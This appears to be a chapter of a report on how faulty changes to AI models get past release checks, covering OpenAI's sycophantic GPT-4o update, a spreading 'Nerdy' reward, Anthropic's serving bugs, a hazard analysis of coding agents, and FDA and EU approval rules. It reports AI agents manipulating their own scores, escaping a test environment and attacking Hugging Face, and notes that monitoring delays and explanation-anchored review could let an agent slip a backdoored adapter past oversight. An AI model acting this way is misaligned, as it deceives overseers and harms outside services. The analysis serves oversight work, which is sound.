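A reviewer who knows what to look for can find a faulty average in a training script. AI developers have also published accounts of faults that nobody was looking for, which passed the usual checks and were discovered only in use. In most public cases, people rather than AI agents made the changes, but the cases are still relevant because an agent's change would have to pass much the same checks.

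### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

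OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals that OpenAI weights and combines. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

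Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If the agreement signals have a total weight of w, the rewards are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.2. Two changes that each add 0.15 to w would pass if tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

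OpenAI then tested the combined model in several ways.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None specifically measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | The measures included ratings and preferences, which can favour agreeable answers |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

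The user trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

The testers' impressions conflicted with the good scores, and OpenAI released the model because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete on Friday, April 25, and the problem was clear by Sunday. To limit the harm, OpenAI that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

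In its first public explanation, which Willison (2025) called relatively thin, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, it also described changes to its approval process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes.

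The new tests should catch another sycophantic model. Letting a tester's unease stop a release is the more useful change for problems that nobody has identified yet.

### A reward that spread

Another fault at OpenAI took months to trace. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no evaluation score dropped and no training measure spiked. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

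ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward that encouraged this style. Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per answer, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned creatures.

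OpenAI had given this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the pattern. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the creature words.

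Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a more serious habit could spread in the same way. In the function-calling case, an agent might reward structured commands only on requests that need them and still produce a model that issues commands during small talk. A checker could find a new verbal habit with little effort by counting words in answers from successive versions of a model, without deciding beforehand which words to look for.

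### Faults outside the weights

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to its weights. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Claude degraded some of its answers, and Anthropic published a post-mortem on September 17. Like OpenAI in its two accounts, Anthropic did not attribute the original changes to an AI agent.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.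 It could make the software leave out the most probable next token.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic planned to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

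Comparing checkpoints would not have revealed the problem, because the weights were the same. The company with the function-calling adapter should therefore repeat some of its tests in the software that will serve the model to customers. For example, a server that loads the adapter onto the wrong matrices could ruin a model that passed every earlier test.

### How much these cases prove

One case proves that a kind of failure can happen and that a particular set of checks can miss it, but not how often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If those five include the April update, one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.5% to 72%, at 95% confidence. That range holds only if the other four had no serious undiscovered faults.

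The cases also come from the accounts of developers, who rarely publish the faults they caught before release and may not publish every fault they found afterwards. Their explanations of the cause can be tentative. For example, OpenAI found evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but no evidence that it did so broadly.

The best-known recent failure caused by AI agents was an attack on computer systems rather than a faulty change to a model. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of their test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

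The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered the incident in a November letter to the British prime minister. According to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) account of the letter, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. An agent that can change its own score can also make a bad model look good, so a checker should keep the scoring system on a machine the agent can't reach.

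### A hazard analysis of coding agents

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power map who controls what and look for ways the arrangement could fail, without waiting for enough accidents to calculate a rate. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to coding agents inside an imaginary AI laboratory, assembled from real developers' public documents. The group includes researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a risk-management organization. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm.

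Carlucci and colleagues first used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which checks whether a written plan assigns every job to somebody. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents name nobody with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, and nobody who keeps the rules on access up to date. One named role can approve temporary use of a model before its audit is finished, but no named role can withdraw that approval. A laboratory may have filled these roles without saying so publicly. California law requires two of the unassigned jobs, assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it every quarter, so the researchers argue that outsiders should be able to see who does them.

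The second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, lists commands that would be dangerous if given wrongly, too late or not at all. In one scenario it produced, staff stop an agent only after it has done damage, because the warning or the decision took too long. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. In the replay experiments described earlier, 100 steps of LoRA training on a 7-billion-weight model took about six minutes. An agent could therefore train and submit an adapter before the monitor's warning arrived.

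With the third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, the researchers looked for ways that safeguards could weaken although everyone does their job acceptably. They found four:

- **Shared drift:** Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never found anything and leave review rules unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken oversight.
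- **A new model:** An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors still have settings meant for the old one.
- **A codebase full of the agent's work:** Tests and documents increasingly reflect the agent's judgement, so its consistent mistakes become part of the standard for checking later changes.
- **Review anchored to an explanation:** The reviewer reads the agent's account with the code and confirms what the agent meant to do, without judging the code independently.

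When the same pressures weaken several safeguards at once, they do more harm than the decline of any one safeguard would suggest. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, 0.1% of faults get past all three. If every miss rate rises to 30%, 2.7% get past all three, which is 27 times as many.

AISI has tested something close to the fourth pattern, with an AI reviewer instead of a person. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. The result supports the advice to judge a change before reading the agent's explanation of it, although private reasoning is not the same as a report written for a reviewer.

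The analysis contains no evidence that any of the four patterns has occurred in a real laboratory. It relies on published descriptions of how work should happen, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no estimates of likelihood or severity. Different analysts might have found different hazards, and language models suggested some of the candidate hazards. The third method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that hides a backdoor.

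Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers keep tracking figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence. The number of changes per reviewer seems especially useful because OpenAI's researchers now each direct almost 48 hours of agent work per working day, according to ai-monitor.

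### What people approve inside AI laboratories

Documents published by AI labs describe human approval mainly for code. Carlucci and colleagues derived two working assumptions from materials by Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers who study AI control: a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it enters the codebase, and a person usually has to approve any command that is not on a list of permitted ones. They caution that some developers may not do both.

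Neither assumption covers every way to change a model. In the function-calling case, the training script would be reviewed, but the dataset could go straight into storage, and the adapter is only a file of numbers. An agent could also start training with an already permitted command.

OpenAI's 2025 account describes the release as a second point of approval. Staff test many small adjustments to the training separately, combine them and evaluate the resulting model before deciding whether to launch it. This evaluation would cover a dataset or reward written by an agent, but only in combination with many other changes. If the model turned out badly, staff would still have to work out which change was responsible, as they did with the goblins. A model used only inside the company might never reach a public launch.

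Monitoring does little to fill this gap, because it is meant to find dangerous actions and because Anthropic's staff read only a few dozen of the flagged records each week.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It warns that progress could outpace developers' ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The primer presents its measures as options for developers, not requirements. This is consistent with AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says the institute wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose rules.

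In August, IFP proposed that the US Congress require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research, as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also recommended public funding for verification technology. Such a law would give outsiders more information about how a laboratory approves changes, but would not by itself set a standard for accepting them.

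### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for AI software in medical devices that keeps changing. A device's maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without another application.

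The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices divides such a plan into three parts. The last column applies them to the imagined case.

| Part | What it contains | For the function-calling model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited set of planned changes, each specific enough to test | LoRA adapters of rank 16 or lower, trained only to improve function calls |
| Modification protocol | Rules for data and retraining, tests with pass marks, and steps for releasing the update | New requests on which the agent has never received a score, general questions for both models, and a limit on lost refusals |
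| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls them | Unwanted commands in ordinary chat, and conflicts with earlier adapters |

A significant change outside the description generally needs a new application. The maker should not release a change that fails the protocol's tests.

The procedure addresses two weaknesses in how OpenAI handled the April 2025 update. The maker sets the pass marks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to explain away bad ones. The maker must also assess the changes together. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each had looked beneficial. But a plan contains only the tests its author thought of, so the update would still have passed under a plan with no test for flattery.

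For the function-calling adapter, such a plan would require the company to test the 19-point gain on new requests and look for losses in the abilities named in the protocol. The tests would still miss the backdoor unless the protocol included a search for triggers. The company should write the plan itself, because an agent that chose its own tests could leave out the ones it expected to fail.

This approach suits medical devices better than language models. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans has one stated use, so its maker can list most of the ways a change might harm patients, whereas a chat model's uses are open-ended. The plan must also describe changes before anyone makes them, which is reasonable for a monthly fine-tune but not for an agent free to invent new architectures or rewards.

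### The European compute threshold

European law instead sets out when someone who changes another company's model takes on the provider's legal duties. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Under the guidelines, someone who changes such a model takes on the provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a change that uses one third of the original model's training compute.

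A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the company started from another developer's model with 4 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The original training took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 8 × 10²². If the agent trained the adapter on 9,600 examples of 500 tokens each, or 4.8 million tokens, it used at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is roughly 700,000 times higher. The agent would have needed about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach it.

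The compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, two people will get similar answers, and the many small companies that fine-tune models don't have to document each model as if they had built it. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first.

However, compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Under the compute test, the insecure-code fine-tune that made GPT-4o hostile would count as minor, while a very long run that barely affected the model's answers could count as major.

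Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to a test for side effects either. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the provider's duties mainly concern technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Someone who modifies a model has these duties only for the modification. Duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training.

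The AI Act has a rule closer to the FDA's, but it is for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care. If the provider of a system that keeps learning describes future changes in its first compliance assessment, those changes do not trigger a new one. The function-calling model would fall under this rule only if the company used it in a high-risk system. Otherwise, these provisions would not require the company to test the adapter for side effects before giving it to customers.
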